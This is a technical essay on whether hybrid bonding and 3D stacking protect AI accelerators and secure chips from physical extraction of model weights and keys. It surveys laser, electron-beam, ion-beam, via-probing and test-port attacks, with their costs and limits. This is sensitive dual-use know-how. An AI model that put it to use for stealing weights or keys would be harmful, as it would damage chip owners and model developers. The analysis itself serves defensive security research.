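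This holds best for two dies bonded face-to-face. The signal goes up through the metal layers of one die, across the joint and down through the metal layers of the other. It may still run sideways inside either die to reach its pad, but it does so on ordinary chip wiring, without the large drivers needed to send signals across an interposer. That wiring is also harder to reach than in an ordinary chip, because an attacker cutting in from the front would have to get through the other die first.

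In a face-to-back stack, the premise is true only in a narrow sense. With both dies front down, a signal from the upper die comes out of its TSV among the lower die's metal layers and has to travel from there to the right transistors. Because TSVs can't be placed anywhere, the signal may have to run sideways to reach one and sideways again after leaving it. At 1,500 signals per square millimetre, evenly spread crossings would be 26 micrometres apart. If the designer groups them, they will be further from the circuits they serve. So there are still sideways wires, but they are inside a die and probably tens or hundreds of micrometres long. Their load is larger than that of a face-to-face joint and much smaller than that of an interposer wire.

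The premise fails when several dies sit next to each other on a larger one. Intel's Clearwater Forest bonds its compute dies onto base dies that act as active interposers, according to Tom's Hardware. A signal between neighbouring compute dies would go down through one hybrid bond, along a wire in the base die and up through another. At the earlier figure of 10 femtofarads per 50 micrometres of on-chip wire, each millimetre of that wire adds about 0.2 picofarads, more than three times the estimate for the bond alone. An active base die can contain amplifiers along the route, which shorten each stretch of wire but give an attacker more transistors to target.

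Hybrid bonds can also go on an ordinary interposer. Woychik and colleagues describe silicon and glass interposers that accept both solder and hybrid bonds. Using hybrid bonds there would remove the microbumps but leave the long wires, and with them most of the need for large drivers.

Most AI accelerators that use hybrid bonding are 3.5D packages. In AMD's MI300, compute dies are hybrid-bonded on top of other dies, and the stack sits on a silicon interposer beside its HBM. The bonds remove the sideways wires within the stack but not those between the stack and its HBM, so an attacker who wants the model's weights can still try to read them as they travel from the HBM to the stack.

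### What counts as practical

Hybrid bonding makes no difference to an attacker with an oscilloscope and a soldering iron, who could not have read the wires on an interposer either. It matters to an attacker who can rent a laboratory. Whether an attack is practical for that person depends on how long the work takes, how many chips it destroys and how valuable the secret is. An attacker might spend months and ruin dozens of processors to get the weights of a leading AI model, but would not do so for a licence key to one program.

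Much of the work also has to be done only once, as it did on the VU9P. Even if finding the drivers on a hybrid-bonded processor took a hundred times longer, a group that had worked out the layout could reuse it on every processor of the same model.

The best available evidence on the difficulty is *Failure Analysis in Transition* (Kottur, Takia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of engineers and researchers about finding faults in modern chips. When asked which new architecture was hardest to analyse, 54% chose hybrid bonding, 24% chose gate-all-around transistors (a new transistor shape), and 14% chose backside power delivery.

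Kottur and colleagues collected about a hundred anonymous responses but do not report the exact number or the response rate. Packaging and test companies made up 22% of the respondents, companies that design chips without manufacturing them 19%, and failure-analysis laboratories 16%. The rest came from equipment makers, software vendors, universities and others. In a random sample of a hundred people, the 54% would have a margin of error of about ten points and still be well ahead of the runner-up, but this sample was not random. Of the respondents, 69% worked with chiplets, 3D products or similar packages, so they were more likely than other engineers to have struggled with hybrid bonds.

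The respondents were also talking about finding faults rather than extracting secrets. The three problems they mentioned most were detecting voids, gaps and misalignment at the joint; cutting a cross-section without damaging what they wanted to see; and dealing with warped wafers and dies. None of these involves reading a signal. On backside power delivery, by contrast, 75% said the hardest part was electrical probing from the back. The survey therefore suggests that it is hard to see a hybrid bond or cut into it cleanly, but it gives much less support to the premise that the signal can't be read elsewhere.

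The 54% is also weak reassurance because manufacturers can't sell parts that they can't inspect, so they have to build tools that see into these joints, and attackers will be able to rent them. In the same survey, 72% said that non-destructive methods needed improvement more than destructive ones. Asked what would speed up their work, respondents gave better imaging of buried structures the highest score, 8.18 out of 10. In 2021, when 3D packaging was mostly limited to HBM, an article published by ASM International already called for researchers to assess the vulnerabilities of the lower dies in a stack.

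The strength of this reply depends on what the new tools measure, and most of them look at structure. Woychik and colleagues describe X-ray microscopy, which can show buried copper but becomes slow as features approach a micrometre and is also limited by radiation dose. Acoustic microscopy detects gaps with sound waves, but its images are noisy and have little contrast at fine pitches. Woychik and colleagues expect machine learning to combine several such methods. Other researchers measure heat. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) reports a thermal conductivity of 1.76 to 4.34 watts per metre-kelvin in a buried pad layer that is 25% copper, where the copper content alone would predict about 100. The low value may indicate poor heat flow across the joint, which is useful for a manufacturer to know. None of these methods shows whether a pad is carrying a 1 or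 a 0, though they could help an attacker map a stack and decide where to cut.

Tools that use lasers to find electrical faults are closer to what an attacker needs. In the magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026), Kristof Jacobs of imec describes how to find a bad joint in a long chain of hybrid bonds. A laser scans the chain while an instrument measures the chain's resistance, which changes when the beam warms a bad joint. If the chain is broken, no current flows, so the instrument measures capacitance instead, and the image changes at the break.

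To see finer detail, Jacobs needed to bring the lens closer than the electrical probes allowed. He moved the contacts out of the way by printing thin silver wires onto the chip, over an insulating film sprayed from a can. The preparation takes less than two hours, and a modified office projector can supply the light that patterns the film. He calculates that bringing the lens closer improves the resolution from about 700 nanometres to 176. He used the sharper version to find a fault in a chain of tiny vias, but did not demonstrate it on hybrid bonds.

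The equipment is modest, but the chains were test structures that imec had built with contact pads at both ends for measurement. Jacobs also removed the top wafer's silicon above the chain before he started. A processor on sale has no such pads on its data connections, and the silicon above them may contain the transistors that make it work. An attacker also lacks the layout, which imec's engineers had. The manufacturer's engineers can use a dead chip or a special test wafer, but someone stealing data needs the processor to keep running.

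## Optical reading through the back of a stacked die

Every signal that crosses a hybrid bond starts and ends in a transistor, which a laser may be able to read even if nobody can open the bond. The stack must therefore also block optical access to those transistors, and how well it does so depends first on which way each die faces.

### Which transistors stay in view

The metal wiring on a die's front blocks infrared light, but Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues point out in *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?* that the back has no such protection. A laser can normally reach the transistors only through the back, and only if no other die's wiring is in the way.

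In a face-to-face pair, the upper die lies front down with its back toward the cooler, like a single flip-chip die. Once the lid is off, a laser can read it the same way, and the joint underneath doesn't affect the measurement. The lower die lies front up, so light from above would have to pass through the wiring of both dies. From below, solder bumps and the interposer or package substrate cover its back, and TSVs run through the silicon. An attacker could remove the substrate, but it carries power to the whole stack, which would then need another supply.

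In a face-to-back pair with both dies front down, the upper die is as exposed as in a face-to-face pair. The lower die is better hidden, because the upper die's wiring covers its back and its own wiring covers its front. The same is true of every die below the top one in a taller stack.

| Die | What lies towards the cooler | What lies towards the package | Can a laser reach its transistors? |
|---|---|---|---|
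| Top die of any of these stacks | Its own bare back | Its own wiring | Yes |
| Lower die, face-to-face | The wiring of both dies | Its own back, bumps, then interposer or substrate | Only from below, after removing what carries its power |
| Lower die, face-to-back | The upper die's wiring | Its own wiring | No |
| Middle die of a taller stack | Wiring of the die above | Its own wiring | No |

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security*, argue that stacking protects against simple photonic attacks because these require a thinned wafer and the extra layers shield the transistors. This holds for a buried die but not for the top one. In *Physical IC debug* (2008), Boit, Schlangen and colleagues described thinning the silicon to 50 to 100 micrometres as typical preparation for analysis through the back. A manufacturer that thins the top die to 50 micrometres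 before bonding has already done this, which may save the attacker some work.

In a two-die stack, every signal that crosses the joint has a transistor in view through the back of the exposed upper die. Signals going down have their drivers there, and signals coming up have their receivers there, whose input transistors respond to the signal's voltage. Receivers should be harder to read than drivers because they are small. Signals between two buried dies have no transistors in view.

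A designer could shield a key by keeping it, and every circuit that handles it, in the lower die. This is harder for a model's weights, because the compute dies have to multiply by them. In AMD's MI300 and Intel's Clearwater Forest, the compute dies are on top, where they are easiest to cool.

### How small a spot a laser can make

A microscope can separate two points if they are at least about λ/(2NA) apart, where λ is the wavelength and NA is the lens's numerical aperture. The numerical aperture is the refractive index of the material in front of the lens multiplied by the sine of the half-angle of the cone of light, so it can't exceed 1 in air. With 1.3-micrometre light, a lens with an NA of 0.86 can separate points about 0.76 micrometres apart.

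A solid immersion lens can resolve finer detail. It is a small lens, made of silicon or a similar material, that sits directly on the back of the die so the light doesn't cross any air. Silicon's refractive index is about 3.5, and numerical apertures near 3 are achievable. At a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres, the formula then gives a resolution of about 0.22 micrometres. *Comparative Study of E-beam and Optical Probing Approaches in Attacking the ICs* (Amini, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at about 0.2 micrometres with such a lens and 1 micrometre without one.

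Visible light can resolve finer detail, but silicon absorbs it. A patent from Sandia National Laboratories, *Visible light laser voltage probing on thinned substrates*, describes thinning the silicon drastically to let the light through. Light of 785 nanometres would resolve about 130 nanometres with a numerical aperture of 3, but it can disturb the circuit it is meant to read.

Stacking can reduce the benefit of a solid immersion lens. If the manufacturer bonds a blank slab of silicon over the top die to stiffen it, infrared light passes through the slab, but the insulator at the joint has a refractive index of only about 1.45. Light that arrives too far from perpendicular reflects off the insulator, which limits the useful aperture to about 1.45 and the resolution to about 0.45 micrometres. These limits follow from ordinary optics, but there seem to be no published measurements on a product.

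Bonds at a 6-micrometre pitch are nearly 8 resolution widths apart for the 0.86 lens and 28 for a solid immersion lens, so a laser can easily separate one driver from the next if each sits near its own pad. At a 1-micrometre pitch, the 0.86 lens can barely separate them. Neighbouring bonds would blur together under the solid immersion lens only at the 200-nanometre pitch of the imec and EV Group research.

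Ordinary logic is packed much more tightly than the bonds. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) describes single gates at 7 nanometres and below as very difficult to see, even with a solid immersion lens. *Investigating Decap LVP for On-Die Dynamic Voltage Droop Measurement* (2025) reports laser probing on 5-nanometre test chips, but the targets were capacitor cells that steady the power supply, whereas an attacker after data has to read logic cells. The capacitor cells don't switch, and they pick up less interference from their neighbours than logic cells do.

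### Finding a bond's driver

By the earlier estimates, a hybrid-bonded connection has up to about six times the load of a short wire inside a die, so its driver should be larger than a typical gate. But the driver would be far smaller than one for a side-by-side connection, and a processor contains many amplifiers of similar size for its own longer wires. Size alone would therefore not be enough to identify the driver, although it was on the VU9P.

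The layout might reveal where the drivers are. If a designer puts one driver under each signal pad, thousands of identical circuits will repeat every few micrometres, and regular patterns are easy to see in an infrared image. Scattering the drivers would hide the pattern but would make the wires slightly longer.

An attacker can also find part of a circuit by its activity. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) does this by making the activity vary at a chosen frequency, so that the circuit stands out on a laser map. Someone who controls the software could do the same by sending a repeating pattern between the two dies. The paper tested single dies, but the upper die of a stack looks the same under the microscope.

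In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues automated much of the search. They loaded hundreds of random keys into chips they controlled, took a laser image for each, and trained neural networks to predict the key from the image. They didn't need to tell the networks where the key was or what a stored 1 looked like.

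One target was a 20-nanometre FPGA that needed no preparation because the back of its silicon was already bare. With 50 images, a network could learn to read a key bit perfectly from a small section of the image. Those images would cost $509 at a rental price of about $300 an hour, including an operator. The hardest target was a microcontroller whose memory was full of other random data, and the researchers estimated that about 800 images of it would cost $52,000. They tested the networks on new images of the same chips and didn't try to read a key from a second chip, although they expected that to work.

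Chips made with old and new manufacturing processes were closer in how hard they were to read optically than the process names suggest. Each memory cell in the 20-nanometre FPGA's key store measured 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, larger than the cells in the 180-nanometre microcontroller, because designers had enlarged it to limit leakage current. A key store on the top die of a stack could therefore be an easier target than the joint beneath it.

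The method reads stored values rather than moving ones. In one version, the researchers varied the chip's supply voltage at a known frequency, and the light reflected from switched-on transistors varied with the voltage. Each image took 2 to 13 minutes, and the data could not change during that time. To read data crossing a joint this way, an attacker would have to stop the clock at the right moment.

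### Power wiring on the back

Backside power delivery obstructs lasers more than hybrid bonding does. Moving the power wiring to the back simplifies the wiring on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors, according to imec's *Backside power delivery*. But the factory also thins the silicon to less than 100 nanometres and covers it with dense metal that blocks infrared light, according to Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025).

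A die with its power wiring on the back has metal on both sides of its transistors, so a laser meets metal from either side. Because power enters most packages from below, such a die will often sit with its power wiring towards the package and its signal wiring towards the cooler.

Intel developed PowerVia, its version of backside power, for its 20A and 18A processes and first debugged it on a separate test process, according to Intel's *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance*. The compute dies of Clearwater Forest use 18A, so an ordinary laser microscope should not be able to read the top of that stack. If a signal runs between a die with backside power and an older die beside it, the laser can still read the signal at the older die.

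In 2024, failure analysts were warning that this change would take away laser probing, their main tool. Kirby and Gu, in *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, a white paper from the instrument maker Thermo Fisher, wrote that lasers could no longer reach the transistors unless an ion beam first cut a way in. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, a 2026 conference paper, treats the loss of laser probing as settled and uses test data and simulation to choose where to cut. Most published work since 2025 has been about replacements for laser probing, few of which would help a thief.

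Several of them rely on heat. Chinone and Tominaga (2025), in *Innovative Thermal Approaches to Fault Isolation in Three-Dimensional Semiconductor Structures*, describe switching a fault on and off repeatedly and finding the warm spot with an infrared camera. Both work for Hamamatsu, which made the microscope used on the VU9P. The switching usually repeats less than a thousand times a second. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) reports locating a failure in 2-nanometre logic with a thermal camera of this kind. Heat gets through metal but spreads out and changes slowly, so an attacker could use it to see which part of a die is busy, but not to read the bits on a link that carries billions of them a second.

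Other tools have similar limits. In *Recent Developments in EOTPR Towards a Fully Automated Tool*, White, Alton and colleagues (2025) used pulse echoes to locate faults inside a die and suggest the method for chips with backside power, but the echoes show breaks and leaks, not data. Detectors that see light out to about 2.5 micrometres give better images of these chips, according to *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026), a report on a meeting of 75 specialists. They cost more, and the longer wavelength lowers the resolution.

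Chipmakers have made progress in finding faults in chips with backside power. In *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery*, Senger, Posada and colleagues at Intel (2025) say they have built a complete process for doing so, using new probes, new ways of preparing the die and better electrical diagnosis. Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025), from TSMC and Thermo Fisher, presented a poster, *Die Level Fault Isolation*, on using an electron beam to analyse a device from TSMC's A16 process, which has backside power. Among the replacements for optical probing, electron beams come closest to what an attacker would want.

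### Reading with electrons

An electron beam knocks low-energy electrons out of the surface it hits. The number that reach the detector depends on the voltage at that spot, so a scan produces an image in which high and low voltages differ in brightness. Holding the beam on one spot gives the voltage waveform there.

Amini and colleagues compared electron-beam and optical probing on a 180-nanometre programmable chip running chains of ten inverters, which are circuits that flip a bit. The optical signals got worse as the chains switched more slowly, and at 100 kilohertz they were hard to separate from the noise. The electron beam still worked at 100 hertz and could also image constant voltages. It can resolve about 1 nanometre, but at the settings used it picked up signal from a region about 35 nanometres across. Other researchers have recorded signals at 2 gigahertz with an electron beam.

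The preparation is much harder. Electrons can't pass through thick silicon, so Amini and colleagues ground the die down to 25 micrometres, cut a trench with an ion beam until about 3.5 micrometres remained, and polished that down to the level of the insulating trenches between the transistors. They needed to expose only the area of interest, but an attacker would first need optical methods to find it. The chip also has to run inside a vacuum chamber.

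Thin silicon spreads heat poorly. One die that the researchers had ground to 25 micrometres cracked after several cycles of operation, lost a piece and stopped working. An attacker would find it harder to cool an AI accelerator, since a vacuum rules out both air cooling and a transparent liquid over the exposed spot. The processor would have to run far below its normal power or be halted with the secret in its registers. An electron beam is well suited to a halted chip because it can capture a constant voltage in a scan of several seconds.

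Stacking changes little for reading with an electron beam. The beam can reach the transistors of a conventional top die through a trench in its back, but it is no better than a laser at reaching those of a buried die. Backside power makes access harder because the metal in the way also feeds the circuit that the attacker wants to keep running. Kirby and Gu say an electron beam can work from the front or the back after careful removal of layers, but Thermo Fisher sells both the beams and the removal tools. Chipmakers who use these tools also have the chip's layout and spare faulty parts, which an attacker may lack.

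### Openings for debugging

Engineers want to regain some of the lost access. Electronics360 reports that designers are adding test points that bypass the normal power path, along with scan chains, which shift the contents of internal registers out through a pin. At the specialists' meeting in 2025, William Lo of Nvidia argued that designers should plan early to make chips easier to probe. One way would be to leave gaps in the power wiring above selected circuits so that a laser could reach them again.

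The manufacturer would gain the most from such gaps, because it knows what lies under each one and could use its existing microscopes to find faults, even in chips that customers return. An attacker would also benefit, and could find the gaps easily because they show up under an infrared microscope. How much a gap revealed would depend on what the designer had put under it. A gap over the drivers for a joint would leave them as exposed as they are on a chip without backside power, while a gap over a test circuit would reveal little.

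A manufacturer could leave gaps only in its engineering samples, but that would require a separate set of masks for the power wiring. The samples would no longer match the chips on sale, and returned chips would have no gaps. The specialists also discussed controlled ways to override security firmware during analysis, and the report describes a tension between strong security and easy diagnosis. Unlike a gap in the metal, which anyone with the right microscope can use, an override can at least require a key.

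The patent *Repackaging IC Chip for Fault Identification* suggests a way to leave the shipped chip unchanged. The engineer repackages the chip and tests it in equipment with an opening that lets an instrument, such as an electron-beam machine, pick up signals. An attacker could do the same, but would have to repeat the delicate work on every chip.

### Scattering the light

Designers can also try to disrupt the reflection. According to the German Research Foundation's page for *OnE-Secure*, a project on optical and electron-beam attacks that it has funded since 2024, no relevant countermeasures have reached commercial chips. Opaque or self-checking coatings are one option, but *CONCEALING-Gate* (2021) notes that adding an active layer to the back takes costly manufacturing steps. A scattering layer inside the die should be cheaper.

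Shen, Asadizanjani and colleagues propose in *Nanopyramid* to place silicon pyramids, 10 to 400 nanometres in size and randomly positioned, between the sensitive transistors and the first layer of wiring. The pyramids would scatter a laser aimed at one register into its neighbours, so the returning light would mix several bits.

The evidence is a simulation of an 8-bit register. On a standard device, a single threshold in the reflected light separated every 1 from every 0. On 100 simulated devices with random pyramids, watching up to 128 different unknown keys pass through raised the attacker's average chance of guessing one bit correctly only from 62% to 67%, where a coin toss gives 50%. The chance of guessing all eight bits would be 0.67 to the eighth power, or about 4%. However, on about 20% of the devices the attacker could still read the bit with high confidence, and an attacker with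 a rack of identical processors could look for one of those.

Shen and colleagues say the pyramids take up no area, use no power and need only a few inexpensive extra steps. Solar-cell makers already etch similar shapes. However, the added silicon could short-circuit the vertical contacts that pass through it, so the factory would have to line each contact hole with insulator. The researchers also say the process needs no extra mask, although one step masks the unprotected areas during etching. They had not yet built a device.

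Their attacker also can't choose what passes through the register. That assumption is reasonable for a key locked inside a chip, but an owner who controls the software can send known data across a joint as often as they like. The pyramids don't move, so each bit would change the reflection the same way every time, and the attacker could learn that pattern for the particular chip before reading the secret. Masking the data has a similar weakness. Krachenfels and colleagues trained a network to recover a bit that existed only as the exclusive-or of two stored bits. The network succeeded on every pair they tried in the FPGA's key memory and on some pairs in the microcontroller.

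## Thinned silicon and through-silicon vias as a way in

From the back of a die, a laser can reach a transistor through the silicon, but an attacker who wants to touch a wire with a needle or cut it has to get through the silicon first. The manufacturer of a stack has already ground away much of that silicon and run metal vias through some of the dies to their backs. Both changes seem to help the attacker, but they also make the chip easier to destroy.

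### Why stacked dies are thin

A standard 300-millimetre wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, but the transistors and wiring take up only a few micrometres at the front. The rest keeps the wafer from breaking during handling. This extra silicon is a problem for through-silicon vias (TSVs), because it is hard to etch and fill a hole much more than ten times as deep as it is wide. A via through the full thickness would have to be nearly 80 micrometres wide. A via through 50 micrometres of silicon can be 5 micrometres wide, which takes up about 1/240 of the area.

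Manufacturers usually etch the holes partway down from the front, fill them with copper, and then grind the back until the ends of the copper appear. The core dies of HBM, which hold the memory cells, are thinned to about 50 micrometres. Twelve of them contain about 600 micrometres of silicon, less than one unthinned wafer. Finer bonds need more careful thinning. According to TechSearch International (2025), Sony has a new thinning process for hybrid bonds at a 1-micrometre pitch, which leaves the silicon more even in thickness.

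Thin silicon saves an attacker some work. A 2019 article in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* describes polishing a die down to 30 micrometres before the finer cutting starts, so a 50-micrometre die needs only another 20 micrometres removed. But rough thinning is not the difficult step, and *Flip-Chip and Backside Techniques* (2019), a tutorial for failure analysts, lists milling, grinding and gas etching as ordinary ways to do it.

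The thinnest dies are the hardest to reach. A die has to be thin if vias pass through it, but then something else covers its back. The top die of a stack usually needs no vias, so the manufacturer can leave it thicker or stiffen it with a blank slab. To work on the back of a 50-micrometre core die, an attacker would first have to remove every die above it.

A plate's stiffness grows with the cube of its thickness, so a 50-micrometre die is about 3,700 times easier to bend than a 775-micrometre one. Stress in the metal wiring on the front also curves the die, and because this curvature grows as the inverse square of the thickness, it is about 240 times greater in the thinner die. In a finished stack, the neighbouring dies hold the thin one flat. Grinding a neighbour away removes that support, and the die may warp, peel off or crack. Thin silicon also spreads heat poorly, which makes an opened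 processor even harder to cool.

Professionals also find this difficult. Zhang, in *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary*, writes that complex packages make it hard to prepare one die without damaging the other components. Zhang works at Nvidia, which has a strong incentive to do this well. An ASM International guide to circuit editing warns that editing cannot revive a device that is no longer intact after the first preparation. An attacker seeking a model's weights can ruin several processors and try again, because every copy loads the same weights. An identity key exists in only one chip, so an attacker seeking the key can practise on other chips but has only one attempt on the chip that holds it.

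### What a via exposes

The back of an ordinary die has no contacts. A TSV brings a signal, a supply voltage or a test line to the back and ends there in metal. The exposed end may be several micrometres across, much larger than a transistor, and a needle can touch it without cutting into the silicon. However, the part that the via connects to covers it. The attacker has to remove that part, and the circuit may not work without it.

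In a face-to-back pair, vias in the lower die carry signals and power to the upper one. In AMD's V-Cache, for example, an extra memory die is bonded on top of the processor die. Both dies face down, so power enters the processor die from below and would still reach it if somebody ground off the memory die. AMD has also sold the same processor die without the extra memory, so the die can run alone, although a part configured to expect the memory might not start. Probing the exposed vias would reveal the signals the processor sends up, but not the data the memory would have returned.

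An attacker's prospects are worse when the compute die is on top, as in AMD's MI300 and Intel's Clearwater Forest. Removing that die exposes the vias that supplied it with data, but also removes the circuits that requested the data. The lower die would not send any weights unless the attacker connected something that could imitate a compute die.

A small hole through the upper die would do less damage than grinding the die away. If the hole can be ten times as deep as it is wide, going through 50 micrometres of silicon takes a hole 5 micrometres across. On a modern process with around 100 million transistors per square millimetre, that would destroy about 2,500 of them. The attacker could thin the area first and make a narrower hole, or look for a spot with no important circuits. It is easier, though, to contact the signal on the way down, at a transistor in the upper die, because every signal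 that enters that die from a via also reaches a transistor there.

In a face-to-face pair, the vias through the lower die carry power and outside connections but not the signals between the two dies, which never reach the lower die's back. To uncover the vias, an attacker has to remove the interposer or substrate, which cuts the power. A processor that uses 500 watts at 0.8 volts draws 625 amperes, and the attacker would have to supply a useful fraction of that through new contacts while leaving room to probe.

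Failure analysts can keep simpler parts working. *Flip-Chip and Backside Techniques* describes grinding through the circuit board under a packaged chip, cutting away the excess and mounting what remains in a new package. That suits a die whose contacts are on its front, well away from the grinding, but in a face-to-face pair the contacts are on the surface the attacker has just exposed. The attacker would gain little in any case, because traffic to the HBM also crosses the interposer, where it is easier to reach.

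In HBM stacks, vias carry data, addresses and power up through the core dies. Grinding off the top die would expose the back of the next one, where the vias are tens of micrometres apart, a spacing that needles can probe. HBM loses its contents within moments without power, so the attacker would have to restart the processor and let it reload the weights. The remaining dies might work, but the processor would have to tolerate a stack with some of its memory missing. If the dies shared lines, the exposed ends would carry data for the dies still running. Nobody appears to have published an attempt.

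### Putting the cover back

The best evidence that a stacked part can survive losing its cover comes from phones. On most phone processors, the memory sits on top in its own package and blocks the view of the processor's back. In *Innovative FA hardware solution to enable system-level debug of 3D ICs* (2026), Endrinal, Saujauddin and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted to watch the processor while it ran real software, because some faults showed up only then. The usual method was to grind off the memory and run built-in tests, but Android can't run without memory.

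The researchers soldered the part to a small board, ground away the memory and the wiring beneath it, and polished the processor's silicon down to a thickness of about 50 micrometres. This exposed the copper vias that had connected the two chips through the package beside the processor die. Bare copper oxidises quickly, so they plated the ends of the vias with nickel, palladium and gold. They then pressed needle-like pins onto the plated ends and wired the pins to a card with a new memory chip, which sat to one side and left the back of the processor clear.

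The processor passed its memory tests at up to 6.3 gigabits per second per connection, close to the 6.4 that this type of memory allows, and ran standard Android stress applications. The rebuilt memory path was longer than the original and uneven between channels, and the team accepted some loss of bandwidth. The pins and card also had to be less than 6 millimetres high to fit under a microscope lens.

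This demonstration undid some of the protection that stacking gave the processor. The memory had blocked optical tools, but the researchers could now use them to observe the processor while it ran ordinary software. However, the part was a stack of two packages with no hybrid bonds. Its vias went round the silicon and were about 210 micrometres apart, a spacing that the researchers believed no commercial contacting hardware could match. That is about 23 contacts per square millimetre. Hybrid bonds at a 9-micrometre pitch have more than 500 times as many, and no spring-loaded pin is small enough for them. HBM also has 1,024 data connections per stack in its third generation and 2,048 in its fourth, while a phone typically has 64. Endrinal and colleagues expect the approach to help with server and cloud processors, but they have not shown this.

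For hybrid bonds, the closest result comes from the imec test chains, which Jacobs could still measure after removing the silicon above them. Electronic Device Failure Analysis notes that other work had already demonstrated such local removal by wet etching on dies and dry etching on wafers. A hybrid joint can therefore survive this removal, but the chains are only copper, so the result doesn't show whether transistors would keep working.

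In the table, "only proposed" includes ideas that follow from how a part is built but that nobody seems to have tested.

| Case | What has to come off | Does it still run? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-back, processor below memory | The memory die | Possibly, since the processor keeps its power | Only proposed |
| Face-to-back, compute die on top | The compute die | The part that uses the data is gone | Only proposed |
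| Lower die of a face-to-face pair | The interposer or substrate | Only with a new power supply | Only proposed |
| Core die in a memory stack | The memory dies above it | Unknown | Only proposed |
| Phone processor under its memory | The memory package | Yes, with new memory beside it | Demonstrated on a stacked part |
| Hybrid-bonded test chain | The silicon above the chain | It conducts, but has no logic | Demonstrated on a stacked test structure |

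### Cutting in with an ion beam

An attacker can also dig into the back of the top die without taking the stack apart. Most defences against digging are on the front, where secure chips often have a mesh of wires. If someone cuts the mesh, the chip resets or erases its secrets. The 2019 article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis says that protection on the back is weaker, and lists dedicated defences against attacks from the back among the most urgent needs.

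The best-known demonstration is *Breaking and entering through the silicon*, by Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues (2013). According to iTnews' *Ion beam used to wiretap secure chips*, the team polished a low-security Atmel chip, a type common in video recorders, down to 30 micrometres. They found the encryption circuits with an infrared camera, dug trenches to them with a focused ion beam, and put probes in the trenches to tap the signals. They believed the attack would also work on highly secure chips with better equipment, which only well-funded laboratories could afford. An abstract for a talk at CCC (2013), the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress, claims that attackers can also set or reset a chip's fuses from the back. Fuses hold permanent settings, such as whether the test mode is locked. All of this work was on single dies, not stacked ones.

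The method works from the back because shallow trenches filled with insulator separate the transistors. An attacker can dig a wide pit to just above the transistors, use the ion beam to cut a narrow hole through one of these trenches to a wire in the lowest metal layer, and fill the hole with metal. The trench already insulates the contact from the surrounding silicon, which saves a step. The top of the contact becomes a pad that a needle can touch. Investigators want this access as well, and a TU Delft thesis, *Backside contacting of individual signals in multilayer ICs for chip forensics*, develops a workflow for making such contacts.

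It is less clear how well this works on recent processes, because most of the evidence comes from engineers repairing their own designs. *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* (2020) describes how a team fixed a timing fault on a 12-nanometre chip. The fault came from a driver that was too strong, so the team cut away half of the driver's area, working through the underside of the chip. The chip's behaviour then matched the team's timing models. The edit was impressively precise, and drivers are also the class of circuit that sends signals to another die. But the team had the layout and was weakening a transistor, and did not have to tap a signal without disturbing it.

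EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) says that many experts consider ion-beam editing impossible below 20 nanometres, but that the company has done it for customers at single-digit nodes and can make hundreds of edited samples of a chip. EAG sells the service, so its claim deserves some scepticism, but customers who test their edited chips would notice if it were false. *iPROBE* models holes of several shapes at 14, 10 and 7 nanometres, and finds that transistors with more than one fin (the thin ridge of silicon that carries the current) are exposed to probing from the back at all three.

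The beam also implants ions and charges the surface, which can damage the chip by changing how nearby transistors behave. *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) describes tests of how far circuits drift when engineers open the last layer with a weak beam, add a protective insulator and do the remaining work with a stronger beam. A chip that drifts a little after editing may still be good enough for an engineer, or for an attacker, who needs it to run only until they have extracted the secret.

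Reaching a transistor is also easier than knowing which one to target. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) finds that ion beams and similar invasive methods have worked on simpler systems, but that public information shows limited success against phone processors. Public information is a poor guide, since people who succeed may not want to publish, but an AI accelerator is a harder target than a phone processor.

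An attacker can treat the top die of a stack like a single die and leave the joint beneath it closed, so the circuit should keep running. However, a needle would put a heavy electrical load on the short connections across the joint, and it reads only one wire at a time. If a model's weights arrive over thousands of wires, an attacker would need thousands of contacts or would have to move the needle from wire to wire. Probing is therefore a poor way to steal weights, though it is a reasonable way to steal a key. Cutting or joining a single wire could be more useful than reading many if that wire controls whether the chip's test mode is available.

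No published work appears to show ion-beam access, via exposure or needle probing on a hybrid-bonded AI accelerator.

### Test paths through a stack

Manufacturers have to test dies after stacking them, but only the bottom die has external contacts, so test commands and results for the other dies have to travel through vias. The IEEE 1838 standard (IEEE, 2019) covers this access, for testing both each die's own circuits and the connections between dies. The standard applies before stacking, after stacking, in the finished package and on the circuit board.

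eeNews Automotive's *1838-2019 test standard for 3D chips adds parallel operation* describes the standard's three parts. A die wrapper register puts a chain of test registers around the boundary of each die. A serial control mechanism carries instructions up the stack, one bit at a time, to set each die's test mode. An optional parallel port moves test data faster. Each die has one test port for the die or package on one side and another for the next die, so the layers pass messages along.

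This is effectively a probe point that needs no grinding. The wrapper registers capture the signals that cross between dies and send them out. An attacker who could switch on the test mode while a secret was in the registers might read it through ordinary contacts on the package, however close together the bonds were. The path would also give access to the buried dies, which lasers can't reach. The IEEE Standards Association has authorised an amendment that would extend testing to connections outside a multi-die assembly, including side-by-side packages.

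The scan chains inside each die work similarly. In normal operation each register takes its next value from the surrounding logic, but in scan mode a switch connects it to the previous register in the chain. Attackers have used this on chips that handle encryption by running the chip until the key is in use, switching to scan mode and shifting out the registers' contents. Manufacturers respond by blowing fuses that cut off the chains, or by requiring a key to use them. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues, 2024) points out that many manufacturers don't disable the test mode completely because they need it for repairs and debugging.

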